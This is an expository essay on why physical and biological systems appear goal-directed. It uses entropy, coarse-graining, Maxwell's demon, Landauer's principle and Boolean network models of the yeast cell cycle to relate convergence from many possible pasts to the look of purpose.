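# Apparent goal-directedness in macroscopic systems: many possible histories, convergence and the look of purpose

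## The argument and the concepts it uses

A physical system is apparently goal-directed when it keeps reaching the same outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles, as if it were trying to get there. Yet the laws governing its parts involve no purposes. Physicists, biologists and philosophers disagree about how to interpret this. One argument is that such systems look purposeful because of how people describe them, and in particular how much detail those descriptions leave out.

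Goal-directedness here means the tendency of a system to reach a particular outcome from varied starts and despite disturbances. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, the physicist Inés Samengo (2017) gives the example of a football match, where the ball may start anywhere in the stadium and still end up in the goal after the players kick and head it. Philosophers dispute whether such a tendency is enough for having a goal.

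If we describe the match in broad terms, by where the ball is and who has it, a great many different starts end with the ball in the net, so the play seems to aim at that result. If we instead describe it down to the last atom, and suppose that the laws of nature fix each moment completely from the one before, there is only one start and one sequence of events leading to the goal. That sequence doesn't look like striving. If anything, it looks arranged, because out of all the ways the atoms might have begun, they began in one that produced a goal. The same event can therefore look like the pursuit of an end under one description, and like design or lucky tuning under another. Anyone who wants to explain the look of purpose should consider all the pasts that would have led to the outcome, not only the one that did.

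### States, laws and histories

Two coins on a table can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose the only fact about each coin is which side faces up. A *microstate* is the complete specification of a system at one time, down to its smallest parts, so the coins have four: HH, HT, TH and TT. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that a given description treats as the same. If an observer reports only the number of heads, HT and TH both belong to the macrostate "one head", and there are three macrostates in all. *Coarse-graining* means describing a system by macrostates and ignoring the differences within them. The coins themselves don't determine which coarse-graining to use, and another observer might report only whether they match, which gives two macrostates. "Ball in the net" is also a macrostate. It contains an enormous number of microstates because it leaves open the ball's spin, the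 goalkeeper's position and the place of every molecule of air.

A *history*, or trajectory, is the sequence of states that a system passes through, and a law is a rule for which state follows which. Under a *deterministic* law, each state has exactly one successor. For example, a pair of coins that obeys the deterministic law "turn the first coin over" might have the history HT, TT, HT. This law is also *reversible*, meaning that each state has exactly one predecessor, so anyone who knows the present state can work out the past. The law "set both coins to heads" is deterministic but not reversible, because all four states lead to HH and someone who finds HH cannot tell which of them came before.

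Samengo takes the basic laws of nature to be reversible, as most physicists do. Walker and Davies (2016) note in *The "Hard Problem" of Life* that, on some interpretations of quantum theory, these laws are not deterministic. Determinism is still a premise of the argument, because it makes the puzzle sharpest. Under a reversible deterministic law, two different microstates never merge into one. Two different pasts of a whole, isolated system can therefore share an outcome only if "outcome" means a macrostate, which is why the argument depends so heavily on coarse-graining.

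In *convergence*, many different starting states lead to one outcome or a small set of outcomes. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. This resting state is an *attractor*, a state (or in other systems a repeating cycle of states) that the system moves to and then stays in. The attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states that lead to it, which here is every position inside the rim.

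*Entropy* gives a way of measuring how wide or narrow a range of states is. It is the number of bits needed on average to say which state a system is in, given a description and a probability for each state, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. In symbols, if state $i$ has probability $p_i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

If the four microstates of the two coins are equally likely, each has probability 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits, because identifying the state takes two yes-or-no questions, one about each coin. If one state is certain, no questions are needed and the entropy is zero. The entropy also depends on how the observer describes the coins. An observer who cares only about the number of heads faces three macrostates with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which give an entropy of 1.5 bits. Samengo's test for goal-directed behaviour is a fall in entropy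 from a broad set of initial states to a small set of final states.

The argument depends most on the concept of a *counterfactual past*, a starting state that the system did not have but could have had under the same laws. If the coins began as HT, then TT is a counterfactual past, and if the ball began on the left wing, then starting on the right wing is another. Sara Imari Walker (2015), in *The Descent of Math*, sees a conflict between this idea and ordinary physics. She observes that something carries one bit of information only if it could have been in either of two states, whereas a fixed deterministic law allows just one outcome at any given time for a given initial state. She concludes that such laws leave no room for counterfactuals, which she describes as "situations that do not happen, but could".

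Put like that, the conclusion is too strong. Determinism rules out two outcomes from the same starting state, but we can still ask what would follow from a different one. The rule "turn the first coin over", for example, covers all four states of the coins, including the three that they are not in. Walker herself grants that the laws permit many universes that never come about. She is better read as objecting that the laws determine what would follow from each starting state but do not explain why the actual one occurred.

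A second worry concerns how people normally reason about causes. They imagine changing one thing in a history, leave everything before it alone, and ask what would have followed. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) describes two problems with this procedure. It yields an alternative trajectory for the universe that apparently violates determinism, because the unchanged past would have produced the unchanged present. It also alters the future while holding the past fixed, which is hard to reconcile with laws that treat the two directions of time alike. A counterfactual past in the sense used here requires no such intervention, since the alternative history obeys the law from beginning to end. But under reversible laws, if the ball had stood somewhere else at kick-off, the world would have been at least slightly different at every earlier moment too.

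### What "many possible pasts" can mean

The phrase "many possible pasts" has at least three meanings, and they come apart in ordinary cases.

Suppose someone steps outside in the morning and finds an unfamiliar car parked across the street. It might have come from the north, the south or the next town. The observer *cannot rule out* any of these pasts. Which pasts remain possible in this sense depends on the observer's records, and we can't infer from them how the car behaves. A camera on a lamp post would narrow them to one without affecting the car.

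With the marble in the bowl, by contrast, an onlooker may know to the millimetre where it began, yet it would still have come to rest at the bottom if it had begun a little to the left or at the far rim. The alternatives here are pasts that *could have occurred* and would have ended the same way, which remains true even when we know exactly what happened. The argument needs this meaning of "possible histories". An account based on ignorance alone would imply that every unexplained event looks purposeful, and that it stops looking purposeful as soon as somebody checks the recording.

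Then there are *many actual runs*, such as a hundred marbles, or the same marble a hundred times. Runs are often the best available evidence of what would have happened from other starts. Samengo gives the example of a car that travels once from one place to another. A single trip does not guarantee that the car drives itself. An observer may credit it with a goal only when its starting point has proved to be arbitrary and the traffic variable. The variety of the starts matters more than their number. A thousand tram trips from the same depot to the same terminus provide no evidence of where the tram would have gone from anywhere else.

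Some systems cannot be run more than once. As far as anyone knows, the history of our universe is a "single-trial experiment", as an entry to FQxI's 2025 essay contest, *How Quantum is Life?*, puts it, so claims about how the universe would have turned out from another beginning rest on theory alone. Even where experiments are easy, "many" needs a measure. A ball can occupy infinitely many positions on a pitch, so saying that most of them lead to the goal requires assigning a weight to each region of the pitch. The probabilities in the definition of entropy supply these weights, but choosing those probabilities also requires some basis.

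### What "apparent" can mean

"Apparent" can mean that something *merely seems* to be there, like the bend in a straight stick when half of it is under water. It can also mean that something is *visible only at one level of description*, like a traffic jam. No single car is a jam, and a list of every car's position and speed need not mention one, but a driver stuck in a jam is not imagining it.

Much of the disagreement about apparent goals is about which of these cases they resemble. Samengo's reasoning suggests that they resemble the traffic jam. She argues that a description specifying the state of every particle contains neither goal-directed behaviour nor the dissipation of energy, and hardly anyone concludes from the absence of dissipation that friction is an illusion. Yet she also writes that purposeful agents do not exist in themselves and are mental constructs of observers, which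 sounds much more like the stick. She qualifies this by allowing that observers and the world both contribute. That seems right, because an observer who can choose any description still cannot choose what the system does under it.

Walker uses "appearance" in both ways. In *The Descent of Math* the appearance is misleading, since she says that neither the evolution of species nor the rise of mathematics requires design, although both may give the appearance of it. But when she writes of the "apparent goal directedness" of living things, she does not mean to explain it away. In her replies to readers, she calls it obvious that higher-level entities can have causal power and says that we still have to understand how.

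### The 2017 contest and Walker's thesis

Samengo and Walker both set out their views in essays for a 2017 contest held by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which supports research on the foundations of physics and cosmology. The contest question was how mindless mathematical laws can give rise to aims and intention. More than 150 people or teams entered, and Aguirre, Foster and Merali (2018) published revised versions of the winning essays in *Wandering Towards a Goal*. FQxI's *Essay Competition Winners* lists Samengo's essay among the third-prize winners and Walker's "Bio from Bit" among the fourth-prize winners.

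*From mindless mathematics to thinking meat?* (2017), Matt Visser's entry, does not accept the question. It objects that talk of aims and intentions already implies consciousness, and that explanation by ends has rarely been useful in physics. The only mainstream example Visser allows is the event horizon of a black hole, whose present position depends on what will fall in later, and he says even that has a mixed record.

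Walker replaced the question of how goal-directed behaviour arises with the question of how macroscopic systems can appear to cause transformations under the constraints of deterministic laws. One of her readers, Bill Stubbs, noticed the change and complained that the two issues are fundamentally different. He is right that an answer to Walker's question would not explain how the first living thing came about, but her question makes the difficulty explicit. Walker wrote in the essay that if deterministic laws describe all of reality, macroscopic systems such as organisms have no "room at the bottom" in which to act as causes.

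In the contest abstract, she proposes that information, as biologists understand it, gives insight into "causal structures that bridge counterfactual histories (and futures)". The later book chapter, *Bio from Bit* (2018), identifies living systems themselves as those structures. Both versions describe this "multiple realizability" as among the most distinctive properties of life and as the source of life's apparent goal-directedness.

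A picture from *The Descent of Math* helps to explain this compressed wording. It has a dot for every possible state of the world and an arrow from each state to the one that follows it. Under a reversible deterministic law, every dot has one arrow in and one arrow out, so different histories never meet. If several arrows enter the same dot, histories that began differently meet there, and nobody tracing the arrows backwards can tell which one actually happened. A natural reading of "bridge" is that a living system contains many such meeting points, so it would have reached the same state from any of several pasts. Since the microscopic laws produce no such meeting points, the dots must stand for macrostates, or for states of only part of the world.

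The words "and futures" add a further claim. Walker told another entrant that to describe life she wanted many paths to be open to a system, which means several arrows *out* of a dot. Convergence does not require several arrows out, and a deterministic law forbids them for complete states. The claim about pasts could be true even if the one about futures were false, so the two need separate arguments.

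The contrast with a single history that looks arranged comes from Walker's earlier work and depends on the concept of *fine-tuning*. An outcome is fine-tuned if almost any small change to the starting conditions or laws would prevent it. In *The Descent of Math*, Walker argues that, with fixed laws, a more complex world needs a more special initial state. Walker and Davies extend the point to the laws themselves, and say that laws selected precisely enough to yield life would be "tantamount to intelligent design".

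On the contest forum, a reader named Jeff Schmitz raised what may be the most awkward objection to the thesis about pasts. He wrote that most of what Walker had shown would also apply to water flowing into a stream. Rain that lands almost anywhere on a hillside ends up in the same river, but few people would say that it was trying to get there.

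## How leaving out detail makes many pasts end in one outcome

The water on that hillside consists of molecules that obey reversible laws. So even after every drop has reached the river, the complete state of the hill, the river and the air at dusk still depends on where each drop fell that morning. Goal-directed behaviour raises the same puzzle, because many different starting states lead to the same outcome even though the underlying laws keep those states distinct.

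For a system with finitely many states, a reversible deterministic law is a permutation. It rearranges the states as a shuffle rearranges a deck of cards, and it never sends two states to the same one. Each state's probability moves with it, so a step only reorders the numbers in the entropy formula, and the entropy of the whole system cannot change. According to *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, substantial changes in entropy arise only when an observer has an incomplete view of the system. The observer may miss small differences between states or see only part of the system. The second case is easier to follow exactly, and a toy system with sixteen states is enough to show what happens.

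### A position and a memory

Suppose a system consists of a position $x$ and a memory $m$, each of which can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The law swaps them:

$$(x, m) \to (m, x).$$

"Memory" here is just a name for a second variable. The law is reversible, because another swap restores whatever was there before.

Now let the memory start at 0. That leaves four possible starting states, one for each position.

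| Start $(x, m)$ | End $(x, m)$ |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

Someone who records only $x$ sees four different starts lead to a single end. If they also record the memory $m$, they see four different ends and can tell where the position began, because the swap has moved the starting value into $m$. If the four positions are equally likely, the entropy of $x$ falls from 2 bits to 0, the entropy of $m$ rises from 0 to 2 bits, and the entropy of the pair stays at 2 bits throughout.

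Every position ends at 0 because the memory held 0 beforehand. If the memory had started at 3, every position would have ended at 3. The law gives 0 no special status, though an onlooker might call it the target of the process.

The convergence disappears if the memory starts out random. Suppose $m$ is equally likely to have any of its four values, whatever the value of $x$. After the swap, $x$ has the old value of $m$, so its entropy is still 2 bits. In general, the entropy of $x$ after the swap equals the entropy of $m$ before it. If $m$ were equally likely to start at 0 or 1, the swap would reduce the entropy of $x$ only to 1 bit.

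The word "random" is ambiguous here. If the memory has one fixed value that nobody knows, all four positions would still have ended in the same place, though we couldn't say where. The convergence fails when the memory varies from run to run along with the position. So whether different pasts converge depends on which features of the past we allow to vary when we ask what else could have happened.

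A used memory does not reliably return the position to 0 either. From (2, 0), one swap gives (0, 2), but a second gives (2, 0) again. If somebody knocks the position from 0 to 3 after the first swap, the second swap turns (3, 2) into (2, 3), leaving $x$ at 2. To bring the position back to 0 every time, each swap needs a fresh memory set to 0. After ten such rounds, each beginning with a knock to a random position, $x$ is at 0 and the ten used memories have an entropy of 2 bits each.

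### One run fits many laws

Suppose an observer sees $x$ go from 2 to 0 once. Both the swap with a blank memory and the law "add 2 modulo 4" would produce this. The addition takes 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 0 and 3 to 1. Each start leads to a different end, so the addition does not converge, and the entropy of $x$ stays at 2 bits. Repeating the run from 2 would not distinguish the two laws, but a run from 1 would, because the swap takes 1 to 0 and the addition takes 1 to 3.

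The difficulty remains even if an observer records the run in more detail. An observer who also tracked the memory would see (2, 0) become (0, 2), and could rule out any law that changes only the position. But a law that adds 2 to *both* variables also takes (2, 0) to (0, 2), and under that law the four positions again end in four different places. Even a complete microscopic record of one history is therefore compatible with both full convergence and none. The law determines where the other starts would have led, and one history is not enough to identify it.

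### Samengo's argument from entropy

Samengo applies the same kind of reasoning to goal-directed systems in general, starting with their flexibility. When a cell copies its DNA, for example, the free nucleotides (the building blocks of the new strand) may begin almost anywhere in the surrounding fluid, but they end up in one precise order. The final state need not be unique, since identical nucleotides can swap places and copying errors occur. But the range of possible states has narrowed enormously, so the entropy of the nucleotides has fallen.

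The fall in entropy is a property of the whole set of possible starting positions. If we already know that $x$ began at 2, its entropy is 0 both before and after the swap, even though the other positions would still have converged. The fall also depends on which variable we choose. A card dealer who shuffles a new deck clearly has a goal, but shuffling takes the cards from a known order to an unknown one, so the entropy of their order rises. To find a fall in entropy, we have to describe the deck by another variable, such as how well mixed it is.

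Samengo then argues that if the basic laws are reversible, so that they never erase the difference between two starting states, the information about where the system began must have gone into variables the observer isn't tracking. It may have left the subsystem, as the old value of $x$ did when it went into the memory. In DNA replication, she writes, the initial location of each nucleotide affects the final shape of the enzymes that help attach it. Or the information may have passed into details too fine to monitor.

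A sealed box of gas shows how fine detail can absorb the difference between starting points. Suppose somebody releases a puff of gas in one of the box's eight corners, and it spreads until it fills the box. An observer who records only "this corner" or "everywhere" sees eight possible starts and one end, so the entropy of what they record falls from 3 bits to 0, although nothing has left the box. The molecules' exact motions still depend on the starting corner, but in practice nobody could work out the corner from them. Physicists would normally say that the entropy has risen, because they count the microstates compatible with each macrostate, and a full box allows far more of them than a full corner. Both statements are correct, since the macrostate has become easier to predict and the microstate harder. Samengo distinguishes the two, associating the familiar rise in entropy with closed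 systems and her own account with open systems that interact with untracked variables.

Such convergence is common in physics. In *The Nature of the Past Hypothesis*, the philosopher Wallace points out that the laws of higher-level systems such as gases and fluids are generally many-to-one and often have attractors, although the underlying laws are reversible. He rejects the idea that physicists get such laws by keeping whatever interests them and discarding the rest. He would like to know tomorrow's leading share prices, but he couldn't predict them from a description that kept only those prices. The gas in the corner of a room, however, obeys the equations of fluid dynamics whether or not anyone is interested in it. A reduced description works when the variables it keeps follow a rule that doesn't depend on the ones it leaves out. In the toy system, "every position goes to 0" is such a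 rule for $x$ as long as each swap is with a blank memory. Once the memories are random, knowing $x$ doesn't help predict its next value.

The last step in Samengo's argument concerns repetition. An enzyme that has changed shape has to return to its working shape before it can attach another nucleotide, which means passing the information on to something else. A system that keeps reaching its goal therefore has to take in ordered material and get rid of disordered waste. Animal cells take in glucose and oxygen and give off carbon dioxide, water and heat. The atoms in glucose sit in a tidy arrangement within a large molecule, whereas the smaller waste molecules can be arranged in many more ways. Samengo concludes that steady goal-directed behaviour requires a metabolism in a broad sense, even in things that are not alive. Energy helps only if the system degrades it along the way. (Why the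 world contains any order to use up is a further question, which many physicists answer with the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.)

### Maxwell's demon and the cost of erasing a memory

Samengo illustrates the argument with a thought experiment from an 1867 letter by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. It challenges the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Maxwell imagined a hot and a cold vessel of gas joined by a small hole, and a being who can see every molecule and open or close the hole with a weightless slide. The being lets fast molecules into the hot vessel and slow ones into the cold vessel, heating the first and cooling the second without doing any work. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, quotes Maxwell's comment that we cannot do this ourselves, "not being clever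 enough".

In Samengo's version, the demon lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, until all the gas is on the left. Each molecule could have started on either side, so the gas loses one bit of entropy per molecule. Someone who watches only the gas sees it end up on the left wherever its molecules started, and Samengo thinks it rather accurate to say that such a gas "wants" to shrink. Someone who counts the demon as part of the system also sees a growing record of where each molecule came from, and finds no change in the total entropy. The demon's memory plays the same role as $m$ in the swap.

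For decades physicists looked for the demon's hidden cost in the act of measurement. Charles Bennett argued in 1982 that a demon with a blank memory can measure and record at no cost in principle, and that the cost arises when it clears the memory for reuse. The physicist Roger Penrose had located it there about a decade earlier, according to de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*. They follow the entropy through one cycle of an engine that Leo Szilard proposed in 1929, in which the gas is a single molecule:

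- Before the measurement, the demon's memory is blank and the molecule may be in either half of its chamber, so together they have 1 bit of entropy.
- After the measurement, the memory matches the molecule's position, and the total is still 1 bit.
- The demon uses this knowledge to let the molecule push a wall and do work, drawing heat from the surroundings. The molecule can then be anywhere again and the record is out of date, so the pair has 2 bits, while the entropy of the surroundings has fallen by 1.
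- Clearing the memory returns 1 bit to the surroundings, and over the whole cycle the demon has gained nothing.

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum heat generated by clearing a memory. In his 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, he argued that computers inevitably perform operations whose inputs can't be worked out from their outputs, and that such operations must generate heat. In return, he wrote, the machine's signals become "independent of their exact logical history". A ball's final position in the net could likewise be described as independent of the exact path it took there.

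His example is a particle that sits in one of two wells, left for 0 and right for 1. The task is to get it into the left well with a single sequence of forces that works wherever it starts. Without friction this is impossible. If we ran the process backwards, the particle would have to go from one exact state to two different ones, which a deterministic law forbids. The difference between the two starts has to go somewhere, and if it goes into surroundings at absolute temperature $T$ as heat, the least possible heat per erased bit is

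$$Q_{\min} = kT \ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $\ln 2$ is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. (Samengo gives the figure as $kT$, without the factor $\ln 2$.) Modern computers use about a billion times more, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025).

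Experimenters held a glass bead about two micrometres across in a laser trap with two wells. They lowered the barrier between the wells, tilted the trap so that the bead ended up in the chosen well wherever it had started, and raised the barrier again. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues report that when the experimenters worked slowly, the average heat released over more than 600 cycles approached Landauer's limit.

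Devices usually get rid of entropy as heat, but Bennett points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a device can also export entropy by randomising the arrangement of something in its environment. The swap, which was described without reference to energy, does this when it clears $x$ by filling $m$. It requires a memory that starts out blank. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues analyse a physical version in which an unknown bit changes places with a small auxiliary system that has two energy levels. At a given temperature, a wider gap between the levels makes this system more likely to be in its lower level, and so closer to blank. But a wider gap also makes the swap take more energy, and the energy required grows without limit as the erasure approaches perfection. Slower methods such as the tilted trap can use much less energy.

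Mandal and Jarzynski (2012), in *Work and information processing in a solvable model of Maxwell's demon*, showed mathematically that a mechanism can replace the intelligent demon. Their device has three states arranged in a circle, and random heat motion makes it jump between them in both directions. A stream of bits moves past it. The device can complete a forward turn only by flipping the nearest bit from 0 to 1, and a backward turn only by flipping it from 1 to 0. If every incoming bit is 0, the random jumps add up to forward motion, averaging half a turn per bit when each bit stays long enough and no load is attached. The device can then lift an attached weight. If the incoming bits are an even mixture of 0s and 1s, the device can do no work, just as a random memory leaves $x$ as uncertain as it was. Mandal and Jarzynski describe the blank memory as a resource that the device consumes.

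Control theory gives a similar result. A controller that can only flip a bit or leave it alone cannot make a random bit more predictable without looking at it. If it looks first, it can flip a 1 and leave a 0, so the bit always ends up as 0. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it lower a system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without looking.

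The philosophers John Earman and John Norton reject this explanation of why the demon fails, because Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law. They argue that a further principle about information is unnecessary if the demon obeys the second law and won't help if it doesn't. Bennett regards this as the best of the objections and largely concedes it, but he still finds the principle useful for showing where the entropy increase arises.

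Bennett is less willing to accept their example of a demon that seems to avoid releasing the heat that erasure requires. The demon follows one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each routine is written for a known memory state, so it can reset the memory without erasing anything unknown. Bennett replies that both routines return to the same first instruction, so two different histories merge there, and this merging releases as much heat as an erasure.

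Kastner disagrees with Bennett more fundamentally, arguing that quantum uncertainty makes measurement itself increase entropy and that the jumps between microstates are random. Random jumps would remove the premise of determinism, but the rest of Samengo's reasoning would still hold. In Kastner's derivation, the entropy of a closed system never falls, so a subsystem that starts out independent of its surroundings still cannot lose entropy unless they gain at least as much.

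### Logic that keeps a record of its inputs

The puzzle is easiest to see in computers. The logical operation AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so three of the four possible inputs give the same output. If the four inputs are equally likely, the entropy falls from 2 bits at the input to 0.811 bits at the output. In *Conservative Logic*, Fredkin and Toffoli (1982) asked how a physical world whose laws never merge states could carry out such an operation without generating heat.

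Their answer uses what is now called the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. One input, the control, passes through unchanged. If it is 1, the other two signals go straight through, and if it is 0, they swap places. To compute AND, we feed the two bits into the control and the first signal line, and a constant 0 into the second. The result comes out on the first signal line.

| Control | First line in | Constant in | Control out | First line out (AND) | Second line out |
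|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AND column is 0 for three of the four input pairs, but all four rows of outputs differ, so anyone who keeps all three outputs can work out the inputs. Samengo calls the other two outputs garbage because they aren't wanted as part of the answer, but they preserve the information that AND leaves out. The constant also has to be known in advance, since the gate computes AND only when the constant is 0.

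Garbage does not have to keep accumulating. Bennett showed that a reversible computer can run a calculation forwards, copy the answer onto a blank tape, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results, leaving only the answer and the original input. This greatly reduces the garbage from a calculation, but a goal-directed system usually has to change the very thing it starts with. For example, a footballer has to move the ball from the left wing to the goal to score. Bennett's method can therefore reduce the garbage to a record of the starting state, but it cannot remove that record.

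### Does freezing water have a goal?

If a system reaches one outcome from many starting states, the entropy of the variables we are tracking has fallen. Samengo also claims the converse, that whenever a system's entropy falls, we can ascribe a goal to it, namely the narrow range of states in which it ends up. Her only condition is that we check that the starting states were varied.

A tray of water in a freezer meets this condition. Its molecules may begin in any of a vast number of arrangements, and they end up in a crystal. If a corner of the ice is melted, it freezes again. When a mole of water (about 18 grams) freezes at 0 °C, it gives off about 6,010 joules of heat and loses about 22 joules per kelvin of entropy, or 3.8 bits per molecule. If the air around it is at −10 °C, that heat raises the air's entropy by 22.8 joules per kelvin, slightly more than the water lost. The information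 about the original arrangement has gone into the air, as Samengo's account requires, so by her criterion we may say that the water has the goal of becoming ice. The gas that spread through the box also meets the criterion if we describe it only by corners.

Samengo could accept this, since she already accepts saying that a gas wants to shrink. But she adds that when a system's entropy falls, observers ascribe a purpose to it only if they see no evident source of order, or if the source would take too much detail to represent. We can ignore the demon and still predict the gas well by saying that it wants to shrink. If the demon stops working two days a week, that prediction fails on those days, and a careful observer has to include the demon in the explanation. With the ice, talk of a goal would add nothing, because the source of order is evident and cold air explains the freezing in a few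 words.

The first half of this reply is weak because it again makes purpose depend on ignorance, so the water would lose its goal as soon as the observer read a thermometer. The point about the effort of prediction is stronger. The engineers who built a self-driving car know where its order comes from, but they can still predict the car far more easily from its destination than from its program. This explains well why people talk about goals where they do. But it also means that the fall in entropy no longer distinguishes the car from the ice, since entropy falls in both. They differ instead in how hard they are to predict without referring to a goal.

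The converse therefore holds only in the weak sense that nothing prevents us from attaching a goal to any narrowing of possibilities. Touchette and Lloyd are more cautious about the related idea of control. They say that controlling a system requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this ability is not enough.

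## Measuring convergence in the yeast cell cycle

Walker's biological example is a model of the proteins that control cell division in fission yeast. It has 1,024 possible states, more than the sixteen of the position-and-memory system but far fewer than a tray of water, whose states nobody could list. That is few enough for a computer to start the model in every state and record where each start leads.

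Fission yeast is a single-celled fungus that grows and then splits in two. Its cell cycle has four phases. In G1 the cell grows and, if conditions are good, commits to dividing. It copies its DNA in S and grows further in G2. In M it separates its chromosomes and divides. The daughter cells then rest in G1 until they are large enough to begin again.

### A network of switches

A *Boolean network* is a set of nodes, each on (1) or off (0), and a rule that sets each node's next value from the current values of the nodes linked to it. *Boolean Network Model Predicts Cell Cycle Sequence of Fission Yeast* (Davidich and Bornholdt, 2008) describes one with ten nodes. The Start node signals that the cell is large enough to divide, and the others stand for proteins or groups of proteins. The complex that drives division, Cdc2/Cdc13, has two nodes, one for moderate activity (Cdc2/Cdc13) and one for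 high activity (Cdc2/Cdc13\*). While the cell rests, the proteins Ste9 and Rum1 keep the complex switched off.

A link has the weight +1 if one node activates another and −1 if it inhibits it. To find a node's next value, we add up the weights of the links from all nodes that are currently on and compare the total with the node's threshold:

$$S_i(t+1)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_j a_{ij}S_j(t)>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{if } \sum_j a_{ij}S_j(t)<\theta_i\\ S_i(t) & \text{if } \sum_j a_{ij}S_j(t)=\theta_i\end{cases}$$

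Here $S_i(t)$ is the value of node $i$ at step $t$, $a_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from $j$ to $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the threshold. In a tie, the node keeps its value. Eight of the nodes have a threshold of 0. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which Walker co-wrote, gives Cdc2/Cdc13 a threshold of −0.5, so it switches on unless something inhibits it, and Cdc2/Cdc13\* a threshold of 0.5, so it switches off unless something activates it. The 2008 text has −1 and 1, but under this rule those values don't reproduce its own table of states. Four nodes that no other node inhibits also have a link of −1 to themselves, so they switch off once nothing activates them.

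When the cell enters mitosis, Cdc25, Slp1 and both forms of the complex are on, and all the other nodes are off. All ten nodes update at once.

| Node | Inputs from nodes that are on | Total | Threshold | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 | stays 0 |
| SK | none | 0 | 0 | stays 0 |
| Cdc2/Cdc13 | −1 from Slp1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ste9 | −1 from Cdc2/Cdc13, −1 from Cdc2/Cdc13\* | −2 | 0 | 0 |
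| Rum1 | −1 from Cdc2/Cdc13, −1 from Cdc2/Cdc13\* | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slp1 | +1 from Cdc2/Cdc13\*, −1 from itself | 0 | 0 | stays 1 |
| Cdc2/Cdc13\* | +1 from Cdc25, −1 from Slp1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wee1/Mik1 | −1 from Cdc2/Cdc13 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cdc25 | +1 from Cdc2/Cdc13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PP | +1 from Slp1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Slp1 has shut down the complex that activated it, and PP has come on. One step later PP switches Ste9, Rum1 and Wee1/Mik1 back on, and then goes off as well. That leaves the G1 resting state, in which only Ste9, Rum1 and Wee1/Mik1 are on. From the start signal to rest, the model passes through ten states, in the same order as the protein activity that biologists observe in living cells.

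### Where all the starts lead

Davidich and Bornholdt ran the model from all 1,024 states, and every run ended in one of 13 attractors, twelve of them fixed states and one a repeating cycle of three states. The G1 resting state was the endpoint of 762 runs, and the cycle was the endpoint of 208. Two other fixed states were the endpoints of 18 runs each, and the remaining nine of 2 each.

They had modelled their network on an earlier one for another species, budding yeast, described in *The Yeast Cell-Cycle Network Is Robustly Designed* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2004). The earlier network has eleven nodes, which gives 2,048 states. These flow into seven fixed states, with basins of 1,764, 151, 109, 9, 7, 7 and 1. The largest basin again belongs to G1.

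One measure of convergence is the share of starting states in the largest basin. For fission yeast this is 762 of 1,024, or 74.4%. (The paper's text gives 73%, but its table of basins gives 74.4%.) For budding yeast it is 86.1%.

The other measure is the fall in entropy, the quantity Samengo uses. If all 1,024 starts are equally likely, the starting entropy is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. At the end, the probability of each attractor is its share of the starts, so

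$$H_{\text{end}} = 0.744\times 0.426 + 0.203\times 2.300 + 2\times 0.0176\times 5.830 + 9\times 0.00195\times 9 \approx 1.15 \text{ bits}.$$

The entropy falls by about 8.85 bits when the three-state cycle is counted as a single outcome. Counting its three states separately would add at most 0.32 bits to the final entropy.

A 2007 preprint of the fission yeast paper provides a useful comparison, because in it Davidich and Bornholdt used slightly different nodes and links.

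| Model | States | Attractors | Share in largest basin | Entropy at start | Entropy at end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission yeast, 2007 | 1,024 | 15 | 77.0% | 10 bits | 1.27 bits | 8.73 bits |
| Fission yeast, 2008 | 1,024 | 13 | 74.4% | 10 bits | 1.15 bits | 8.85 bits |
| Budding yeast, 2004 | 2,048 | 7 | 86.1% | 11 bits | 0.78 bits | 10.22 bits |

The two measures rank the fission yeast models differently. The 2007 version sends more starts to its main attractor but spreads the rest more widely, so its final state is harder to predict overall. The measures can disagree much more than this. If a network with 1,024 states sent half of them to one attractor and half to another, its entropy would fall by 9 bits, more than in either fission yeast model, although its largest basin would hold only 50% of the starts. The basin share is more relevant to a claim that a system tends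 towards one particular outcome, because the fall in entropy measures how far the possibilities narrow, whichever outcomes they narrow to.

The update rule often takes two different states to the same next state, because the model leaves out the heat and waste that would preserve the difference between them in a real cell.

### Why the diagram looks purposeful

Both papers show the results as dots and arrows, like Walker's picture of the world's possible states. The fission yeast diagram shows all 1,024 states, and the budding yeast diagram shows only the 1,764 that flow to G1. In each, hundreds of small branches merge like the tributaries of a river. Many of them join the sequence of states that a dividing cell passes through, which ends at the resting state. The diagrams give a strong impression that the cell is aiming for the resting state and will find a way there from almost anywhere.

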